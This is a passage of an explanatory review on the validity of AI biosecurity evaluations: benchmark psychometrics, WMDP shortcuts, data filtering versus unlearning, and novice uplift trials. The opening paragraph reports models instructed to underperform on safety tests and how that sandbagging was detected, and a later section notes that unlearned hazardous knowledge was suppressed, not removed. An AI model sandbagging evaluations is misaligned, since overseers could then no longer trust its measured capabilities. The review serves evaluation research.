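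Item response theory can also expose some misleading scores. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave 192 models more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. These benchmarks test traits such as refusal and truthfulness, not hazardous ability. They found that the most discriminating questions in every benchmark were roughly ten times as discriminating as the least. They also instructed models to underperform. When a model did so only on certain topics, it failed easy questions while passing harder ones, and a check for such patterns caught 90% of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 10%. A model that underperformed evenly looked like a weaker model, and catching it required comparing its results with its earlier ones. A developer who relies on a low hazard score would want both checks, although models that underperform without being told to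 may be harder to catch.

### The general-ability confound

Convergent and discriminant evidence come from comparing different tests. If a mathematics benchmark correlates no more strongly with another mathematics benchmark than with a history quiz, we have little reason to say it measures mathematics in particular. This is a serious problem when testing AI models, because a model that is good at one thing is usually good at most others.

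Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured the strength of this tendency using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. Similar tasks correlated more strongly, up to 0.93, and dissimilar ones more weakly, down to 0.11, as convergent and discriminant validity require. Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that would explain the correlations, found that a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. This factor increased with model size, measured by the number of parameters. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted by each model's size, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

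Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is a stand-in for size and proposes a statistical model that includes size explicitly. In that model, two large factors replace the dominant one and account for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the thesis suggests, because a version that left size out and only replaced straight-line relations with S-shaped ones gave almost the same result. The new model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

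Among more recent models, scores on different benchmarks seem at least as closely related. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu's data cover 421 configurations of frontier models and 12 benchmarks, four of them built to represent paid professional work. In the 96 configurations with complete scores, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the four professional benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

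*Safetywashing* (2024), unlike these three analyses, includes a hazard test. It finds that hazardous knowledge, as measured by WMDP, rises strongly with models' general capability.

An invented example shows what this can do to a hazard proxy. Four tests, given to the same set of models, correlate as follows:

| | Virology exam | Laboratory test | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology exam | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
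| Laboratory test | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Law | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 |

An evaluator who reported only the 0.81 between the virology exam and the laboratory test would seem to have excellent convergent evidence. But the virology exam agrees just as well with mathematics. Every figure in the table is what one would expect if a single general ability lay behind all four tests, correlating 0.9 with the first three and 0.8 with law. The predicted correlation between any two tests is then the product of their correlations with general ability, which for virology and laboratory work is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. To see what the two biology tests share beyond general ability, subtract that product and rescale:

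$$\frac{r_{VL} - g_V g_L}{\sqrt{(1 - g_V^2)(1 - g_L^2)}} = \frac{0.81 - 0.81}{0.19} = 0,$$

where $r_{VL}$ is the correlation between the two tests and $g_V$ and $g_L$ are their correlations with general ability. Nothing is left over. If the two biology tests had instead correlated 0.93, with the rest of the table unchanged, the result would be $0.12/0.19 = 0.63$, and the evaluator could reasonably claim that they share something specific to laboratory biology.

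Cronbach and Meehl used similar arithmetic to set limits on validity. If a test is meant to measure a quality that is by definition separate from general ability, but its scores correlate 0.9 with general ability, then at most 19% of its reliable variation ($1 - 0.9^2$) can reflect that quality.

However, a model that reasons well in general may also give an attacker the best help, in which case a test of general ability would be a reasonable hazard proxy. The confound is a bigger problem for the claim that the virology exam adds information beyond the mathematics score. It also means that five hazard tests whose scores all rise together provide much weaker evidence than five independent tests would.

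A test can still hold useful information when factor analysis finds nothing distinctive in it. Zhu tried to predict each professional benchmark from the other eleven, first with a single general factor and then with three factors. Three factors predicted scores somewhat better under the best-fitting statistical methods, even though the professional benchmarks had formed no factor of their own. Evaluators could run the same check on hazard tests. They could also analyze a single benchmark with BenchMIRT, a tool from the research institute Ai2 that extends item response theory to estimate several abilities from one set of questions.

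### Refuting a claim and sizing a risk

This kind of evidence is useful for showing that a test does not measure what its name suggests. The claim that an exam measures knowledge of practical virology would be weaker if models could pass it from the answer options alone, if their scores fell sharply on new questions, or if their exam scores correlated no more strongly with scores on laboratory tests than with scores on law tests. Evaluators could run these checks in days. Passing them makes the claim more credible, especially if the checks are very different from one another.

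Item response theory does not help to determine how dangerous the knowledge a test measures is, because its ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Doubling every $\theta$ and every $b_j$ while halving every $a_j$ leaves each $a_j(\theta - b_j)$, and therefore every predicted answer, unchanged. Correlations have the same limitation, because multiplying all the scores on a test by a thousand does not change its correlations with other tests.

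Two hypothetical worlds could have identical test results for every model but different risks of attack. In both, a would-be attacker working with a model of ability 0 succeeds in 0.10% of attempts. With a model of ability 2, the attacker succeeds in 0.12% of attempts in the first world and 10% in the second. The stronger model therefore adds almost 500 times as much risk per attempt in the second world, even though every correlation, factor and item curve is the same in both.

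Medical researchers can check whether a model's exam score reflects how well it diagnoses real patients. Alaa and colleagues propose matching exam questions with the records of similar real patients, then comparing the model's benchmark score with the share of those patients it diagnoses correctly. When they tried this on popular medical benchmarks, they found significant gaps between the exams and clinical practice. A virology exam can't be checked this way because there are no comparable real-world records, and more exams would not supply them.

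## Do the tests separate groups that are known to differ?

In known-groups validation, a researcher gives the same test to groups that already differ in the quality being measured and checks whether their scores differ in the expected direction. For example, virologists should score higher on a virology exam than people who have never studied the subject. This method requires no attack and no second exam, but the researcher must know from other evidence which group has more of the quality.

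The size of the gap matters as well as its direction. *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of the Chinese version of the modified Fresno* provides figures for an exam on how physiotherapists use research evidence. Thirteen experts averaged 115.3 points, with a standard deviation of 36.2, and 33 novices averaged 79.7, with a standard deviation of 25.8. To judge whether a gap of 35.6 points is a lot, divide it by the typical spread within the groups. The result is the standardised difference:

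$$d = \frac{115.3 - 79.7}{\sqrt{\dfrac{12 \times 36.2^2 + 32 \times 25.8^2}{44}}} = \frac{35.6}{29.0} = 1.23.$$

The average expert therefore scored about one and a quarter standard deviations above the average novice.

The same figures give the chance that a random expert outscores a random novice. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the gap between two such people averages 35.6 points and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{36.2^2 + 25.8^2} = 44.5$. The chance that the gap is above zero is

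$$\Phi\left(\frac{35.6}{44.5}\right) = \Phi(0.80) \approx 0.79,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The expert wins about four times in five, against one time in two on an exam that measured nothing relevant. The total also hides some weak questions, because the experts did significantly better on only six of the 13.

Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, warn medical teachers that finding the expected difference between groups is weak evidence that a test is valid. If a suturing exam really measured only sterile technique, senior doctors would still outscore students, because they are better at both. Critics quoted in *Learning to diagnose collaboratively* call this kind of comparison the "grey hair index", since experts are also more likely to have grey hair. Finding no difference is far more informative, because if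 students do as well as senior doctors on a suturing exam, something is probably wrong with the exam. Cook and Hatala found the comparison in 306 of 417 studies of simulation-based medical tests, and 45% of those 306 offered no other evidence of validity.

### Virologists and novices

The virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test answered questions from their own fields. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the correct ones. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 on a four-statement question and one time in 1,024 on a ten-statement question, so the experts' 22%, though low, is well above chance.

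Zhang and colleagues also tested ten novices, whose backgrounds included English, film and psychology. Without AI, the novices averaged 5.1% and the experts 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a related test of laboratory work with human pathogens, the novices averaged 10.4% and the experts 31.0%. The novices had up to an hour and a half per question, so lack of time does not explain the gap. Both tests separate novices from experts, though the same novices outscored the experts when the novices used AI.

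Ten novices is a small group, and this comparison is easy to pass. Virologists differ from film graduates in almost everything to do with biology, including whether they can read a scientific paper, so even an exam in biological jargon would separate them. A comparison between virologists and biologists from other fields would be harder to pass and would give better evidence of what the test measures.

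AI models passed the virologists' mark early. Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that a June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9%, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 later reached 37.6% and 43.8%. By November 2026, the expert mark on the sister test no longer separated models. The 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* all scored between 48% and 61%, with the top five within one percentage point of each other. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that even a comparatively weak open coding model performed roughly as well as the experts on both tests.

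### What an expert's score means for a model

A model that scores 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test is about 2.7 times as far above the novices as the virologists are. Taking this comparison at face value assumes that a score means the same for a model as for a person.

There is good reason to doubt this. People mostly learn virology by doing it, and someone who can explain why a cell culture died has usually seen it happen. Recall and bench skill therefore tend to go together in people, so an exam that measures recall is also a rough guide to bench skill. A language model gets its recall from text, which doesn't ensure that it can interpret what a beginner describes or notice what the beginner leaves out. Cook and Hatala's faulty suturing exam works tolerably well for doctors because their training covers both sterile technique and suturing. A machine trained only in sterile technique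 would score as well as a senior doctor without being able to suture.

A would-be attacker only needs the model to give advice that works, not to do the physical work. But an expert's exam score doesn't measure how well the expert's advice works for a beginner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) makes the related objection that experts write these questions in technical language, yet people often treat the scores as predictions of how useful a model will be to novices, who may not know how to ask.

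Whether models beat experts also depends on the exam. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model beat the human average of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. But every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates, on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols that OpenAI had converted from multiple choice to short written answers. The two exams differ in subject as well as format, so the format may not explain the whole reversal.

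To check whether a test ranks models correctly, researchers need groups of models known to differ in hazardous knowledge. Ordinary models are poorly suited to this because those with more knowledge of virology usually have more knowledge of everything else too. Researchers can instead build models that differ in little besides hazardous knowledge.

### Models kept ignorant on purpose

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a safeguard for open-weight models, but its comparison also works as a known-groups check on WMDP, which the researchers used to measure hazardous knowledge. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on text filtered to remove dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. The strong filter discarded any document containing at least two of the 6,178 technical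 terms they had compiled, which was about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A weaker version used a second filter in the final phase to keep harmless documents that the term list had flagged. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, while random guessing scores 25%. This is a known-groups failure, because a rule that uses no biology should do no better than chance. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reported an earlier figure of 42% and noted that options such as "all of the above" were usually correct.

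O'Brien and colleagues then gave three larger language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, and the researchers set these aside as open to shortcuts. On the remaining 868, the models' scores without the questions work out to between 27% and 34%, which is close to chance. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the researchers had removed only questions that the models got right.

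The table shows how the 6.9-billion-parameter models did. For the fourth row, each model rated every answer separately rather than side by side.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| 868 remaining questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Answers rated separately (1,076 questions) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
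| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the 868 questions, strong filtering removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance. When the model had to rate answers separately, filtering removed the entire margin. Scores on the general tests barely changed, so a difference in general ability can't explain the drop. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because the drop was 8.5 percentage points and the standard error of such a difference with 868 questions is about 2.3 points. Two other combinations of filters gave similar results.

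The filtered models might have scored badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 99,000 more documents of multiple-choice questions, after removing any that contained the blocked terms. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at just under ten points. This is fairly good evidence that what a model has read about biology affects its WMDP score. But the full test is badly flawed, because always choosing the longest answer scores higher on it than either filtered model does.

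The strongly filtered model scored 24 points lower on the shortcut questions, which is surprising if those questions required no biology. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, suggests an explanation. A model that sees only the options may pick the odd one out, which takes no knowledge of the subject, or it may infer the question and answer it, which does take knowledge. The 405 shortcut questions probably include some answered each way, in which case the 868-question subset omits some fair questions along with the flawed ones.

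More capable models also use the answer options as clues. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) studied models that work through a problem at length before answering. On general multiple-choice tests, most of them scored 2 to 15 percentage points lower when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer.

### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with ones they had altered by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The circuit-broken models scored slightly lower on the 868 questions, which would make them the more ignorant group. But when the researchers trained both kinds further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous material, the circuit-broken models' scores quickly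 recovered, while the filtered models' did not. The circuit-broken models had evidently kept much of the knowledge. A low WMDP score after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that a model belongs in the ignorant group, because the knowledge may be suppressed rather than missing.

A score that recovers after unlearning can also mislead. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of WMDP's computer-security questions after an attack designed to restore what a model had unlearned. The longest option was correct for 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, and for one of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the recovery came from better guessing.

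Some developers do the opposite and train models further on biology to estimate what a hostile user could achieve. A higher score afterwards validates the hazard test only if other evidence shows that the model has become more capable. Otherwise, the extra training may have improved the model's test performance without making it more capable.

Specialised biological models allow a check without multiple-choice questions. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with and without viral sequences. They then compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect proteins with laboratory measurements. In the largest models, removing viral sequences reduced the average correlation between predictions and measurements by 0.124 across 31 viral datasets and left it almost unchanged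 across 186 non-viral ones. Most of the viral drop came from one family, the retroviruses. Further training on the removed proteins largely restored performance.

Among their smaller models, however, filtering made no significant difference to these predictions. The unfiltered small models already did so poorly at the task that filtering could not lower their scores much. This qualifies Cook and Hatala's point that a failure to separate groups is strong evidence against a test, because even a good test will give two groups similar scores when nobody in either group can do the task. A test may also fail to separate groups that both score very high. *Deep Ignorance* shows that WMDP can separate models that score between 40% and 53%, but this is little help in deciding whether it can separate two models that both score far higher.

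### The groups that are missing

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in a way that favours agreement with WMDP. They extracted the blocked terms from papers that WMDP's makers had collected, including papers the test's questions were based on. The filtered models would therefore tend to score lower on WMDP even if it were a poor measure of hazard. A stronger check would use a filter built from an independent threat model, or a hazard test written by other people from other sources.

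Filtered and unfiltered models may also differ in recall without differing much in how much they can help. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, so someone who already had the relevant papers might get similar help from either kind of model, despite their different WMDP scores. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the papers may need little help from a model. Testing that claim about uplift requires human participants as well as models.

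There is no known group of successful AI-assisted attackers, so researchers can't run the ideal known-groups test of a hazard proxy, which would check whether those attackers had used higher-scoring models than attackers who failed despite a model's help. The closest substitutes are the volunteers in uplift trials, but researchers have to run the experiment to find out which of them succeed.

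## What do trials with human participants establish?

An uplift trial shows what AI adds only if the people with access to it are otherwise similar to the people without it. If participants choose for themselves, the groups may differ, because those who choose AI may be keener or more confused than the rest. A randomised trial prevents this self-selection by assigning access by chance.

Each participant $i$ has two possible results, $Y_i(1)$ with AI and $Y_i(0)$ without, where 1 means success and 0 failure. Researchers want to know the average difference,

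$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\right],$$

but they only ever see one of the two results for each person. If a coin toss decides which one, the two groups have the same skill and motivation on average, and the gap between their success rates estimates the effect of access. The estimate has an error, because the more gifted people may land in one group by luck. Halving that error takes about four times as many people.

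Access to a model could make participants do worse, since a model can give bad advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a third condition in which the model does the task alone. Without that condition, nobody can tell whether the person and the model achieved a result together or the person merely passed on the model's answer.

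### Eight weeks at the bench

The largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions.

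The five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, keep cells alive, assemble DNA, produce particles of a laboratory virus and measure RNA. The middle three tasks made up the core sequence. The organisers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

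Hong and colleagues preregistered success at all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four people with AI and five without it succeeded at all three.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
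| Core tasks, pooled model | | | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical further task, pooled model | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The cell culture result most supports the view that AI helps, and the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. But it was one of four secondary comparisons. If AI had no effect on any of them and they were independent, at least one would still reach a P value of 0.059 or lower about one time in five. The stronger figure for regular attenders excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed sessions, and they were not a random subset of the participants.

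For the last two rows, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. The model estimates an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind. They also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last step of DNA assembly. So AI probably helped novices get further, though hardly any of them finished.

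### What the trial could have missed

Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For two groups of $n$ people with true success rates $p_0$ and $p_1$, the usual approximation is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

By convention $z_\alpha$ is 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84, which gives 80% power. Take the internet group's 6.6% as $p_0$ and try 22% for $p_1$:

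$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.066 \times 0.934 + 0.22 \times 0.78)}{(0.22 - 0.066)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.233}{0.0237} \approx 77.$$

The groups were almost exactly that size, so the trial could reliably detect only a rise from about 7% to about 22%, more than a threefold improvement. Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement, which lowers the 22% to about 20%. They calculated that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

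The trial's design assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, at which groups of 75 would give 90% power, but the tasks proved much harder than the pilot work had suggested. The result also surprised most of the specialists who had forecast it.

Once a trial has results, the confidence interval is a better guide than power. For the main outcome, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about right.

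Whether that is reassuring depends on the smallest effect that would matter. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* advises researchers to choose that size in advance, aim for 95% power to detect it, and call a result safe only if the whole range of plausible effects lies below it. The Cambridge trial excludes a fivefold improvement, the paper's example of a worrying effect, but not a twofold one, which would double the expected harm if nothing else changed.

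A limit stated as a ratio also means different things for different tasks. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so no model could have raised the success rate by more than a factor of 1.8. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a trial with ten people in each group, a single success in the AI group could produce an infinite ratio, even if a quarter of people could manage the task without AI.

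### Wrong plans and clumsy hands

The transcripts suggest that the models' errors may explain the result. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often gave wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly, the one task of the five that fewer people completed with AI than without. Some readers instead took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that no chatbot can supply.

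Researchers from SecureBio and RAND then examined that task more closely in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The task's first stage needs no manual skill, because participants only have to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set of 17 and the right way to join them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly. The researchers checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

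Only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 16% of the whole AI group but 41% of those whose plan could have worked. If the original count of 56 had been right, most of the failures would have happened during the lab work. On the new count, 31 people used a plan in their last attempt that could not have succeeded however skilfully they carried it out.

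The data don't show that correct advice would have raised the success rate from 16% to 41%, because nobody assigned the workable plans at random. A participant who notices that a model has suggested the wrong piece of DNA is probably also more careful with a pipette. Counting last attempts adds to the problem, since people who kept trying had more chances to correct their plan. If the 31 had received working plans and succeeded as often as the 29, there would have been about 13 more successes, for a total of 25 out of 77, or 32%. At half that rate, there would have been six more, or 23% in all. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say that success at the bench could be "as high as" 41%. To find the true figure, a trial would have to give a correct plan to a randomly chosen half of its novices.

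Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants most, and that they answer poorly worded questions better. Future trials could therefore find more uplift. But better answers to the questions participants asked are weaker evidence of uplift than better experimental results. A participant given a better answer would have gone on to ask different questions, and might still have spoiled the experiment.

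The trial partly supports each side of the argument over tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so inexperience is poor protection. The cell culture result supports them, because 55% of novices learned enough to succeed without AI or a teacher, even though sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye are standard examples of tacit knowledge. However, only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks.

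### The same models on a screen

Zhang and colleagues, whose novices took the virology exams described earlier, found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Over eight sets of biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which the Cambridge participants could also use, so newer models can't explain the difference.

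The trial was smaller and less tightly controlled than the one in Cambridge. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI for two months, and 47 people who could program each did one long task, usually under a single condition. Everybody knew which condition they were in, and a few people found some of the questions online. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, puts the accuracies behind the headline result at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so the assisted novices still got most answers wrong.

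A more revealing result from Zhang and colleagues is that the models alone often beat the novices who were using them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes measuring this by dividing the pair's joint score by the better of the two solo scores, the person's or the model's. A value below 1 means that the pair did worse than one of them would have done alone. On tasks where the model does better alone, a novice gains mostly by copying its answers, so the trial largely repeats the benchmark with a person relaying them. The trial does show that untrained people can get good answers from a model, but it adds little evidence about what they could do with those answers.

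Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. A share of correct answers and a share of people who finish weeks of work are different quantities. The contrast between the studies' results still needs an explanation, and poor manual skill alone is not enough. Suppose that success requires a workable plan, which a novice has with probability $q$, and the skill to carry it out, which the novice has with probability $h$. The chance of success is then $qh$. If AI quadrupled $q$ and left $h$ unchanged, it would quadruple the success rate however small $h$ was. Poor manual skill makes successes rarer and any effect harder to detect, but it doesn't shrink the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it.

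So either the models did not improve the novices' plans much, or the improvement was too small for the trial to detect. For DNA assembly, Rodriguez and colleagues found many bad plans among people who had AI. For cell culture, the internet may already have supplied good plans, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

Novices may also have been bad at getting help from the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants who used AI more or sent more images did better at cell culture. By the eighth week, participants with AI thought it less useful than they had in the second, while those without it had grown more confident that it would have helped them.

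Models that outscored virologists on troubleshooting questions did not make novices much more likely to finish the lab work. This is the kind of failure to look for in the extrapolation step of Kane's argument, which goes from answering questions to helping people. The result weakens the case for using those scores to predict whether novices will succeed in the lab. The tests may still rank models correctly, because the trial compared AI with no AI, not high-scoring models with low-scoring ones. Part of the gap may also come from what the questions left out, such as choosing pieces of DNA, which a computer-based test could have covered. Developers can fix such omissions more easily than a lack of hands-on skill.

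Earlier tests of AI may also miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work because they used charts and images selected for scientific papers, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026). The paper starts to address this with 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments.

### Trials that stop at a written plan

Most uplift trials have involved no laboratory at all. Participants write a plan or answer questions, and specialists grade the result. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* collects the published ones and expresses each as the average score with AI divided by the average score without. These are its main biological entries:

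| Developer or institute | Exercise | Participants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Attack plan | 15 teams | 0.94, not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research questions | 100 people | 1.15, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Acquisition plan | Not given | 2.1, significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | Acquisition plan | Not given | 2.5, significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | Virus reconstruction | Not given | 1.97 |

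RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI tested GPT-4. The ratios rise with later models, which is consistent with newer models helping more, but the exercises and graders also changed. The individual figures are also unstable. When Anthropic retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio on an acquisition plan was 1.5 and no longer significant.

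Trials with trained biologists matter because SecureBio expects the first attackers to be people who could almost carry out an attack without AI. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with doctoral-level biologists, who planned a catastrophic scenario on paper. They averaged 64% of the available marks with the model and 37% with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.7, although the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. A ratio of 1.7 for people with laboratory experience may matter more than a ratio of four for people without it.

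*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports the largest planning trial. It tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, who wrote chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack plans. Some had AI from the start, some never had it, and some wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day. The specialists who graded the plans did not know which ones AI had influenced.

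Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for what they call material uplift. A score had to improve by at least a tenth of its scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, both for plans that people wrote with AI and for plans that they revised with it. Biological plans did not meet this standard, but radiological plans did, so Amazon, whose researchers led the study, added safeguards and retested the model until it fell below the threshold. The radiological result shows that the method can detect an effect, which makes the negative biological result more informative. However, the strictness of the standard weakens the biological result. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that severe corrections for multiple comparisons can hide real risks, and that missing a danger does more harm here than raising a false alarm.

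All these trials share a weakness that Gupta and colleagues acknowledge: nobody carried out the plans, and nobody is allowed to, so the scores record what specialists think would happen. The notebooks from Cambridge show how far a judgement on paper can differ from what happens, even in harmless work, since 56 people seemed to have chosen correctly but only 33 had.

### A trial is a proxy too

A laboratory trial measures uplift more directly than an exam does, but it still measures success at a harmless task. The Cambridge participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stocked inventory, and they did not have to acquire anything, set anything up or hide what they were doing. They did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and the organisers had simplified some of the tasks. Hong and colleagues say their results cannot show whether the participants could have established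 a laboratory or finished a real project of this kind.

Other conditions made the work harder than it would be for an attacker. The sessions totaled 156 hours, about four working weeks, and participants could not study the tasks between sessions or ask another person for help. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. An attacker with a grievance and a year to work might persist longer, or might give up sooner without the wage.

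Nobody knows whether, on balance, these differences make the trial overstate or understate the risk that AI adds. They affect the success rate, and they may affect the ratio between the groups with and without AI differently. If AI helps most with finding supplies or planning the whole project, a trial that omits those stages will underestimate uplift. But a gain in laboratory work will overstate the change in risk if nearly everybody fails at those stages with or without AI. METR (2026), an evaluation organisation whose researcher helped to run the trial, lists the direction of the error among the questions future studies should answer.

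Chan and colleagues suggest separately measuring how well people find information, plan, troubleshoot, do physical work and recover from failure, and reporting each result for different kinds of user. An organised group can turn better information into action by pooling its members' skills, which a lone novice can't do. A state programme may gain little in relative terms because it starts from a high level, but a small gain may matter more when specialists with advanced equipment can use it. The Cambridge trial covers one kind of user. METR wants researchers to begin piloting trials with teams of experts, but expects these trials to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

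### Results that go out of date

METR counts four frontier models launched during the trial. Participants could use GPT-5 from the sixth week and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and developers have since released several more generations of models.

If a trial finds that a model gives novices a dangerous amount of help, the finding stays useful, because a more capable successor without safeguards probably gives at least as much. A finding of little help may not hold for the next model. The Cambridge trial found little help, and the mistakes that 2026 models no longer make are a specific reason to doubt that its result still holds.

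METR proposes a new trial about every six months, with cheaper tests for the models in between. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions ($2.9 million). The trial took four people more than a year, and METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money. The proposal works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release when a trial's results are worrying, so it excludes open-weight models.

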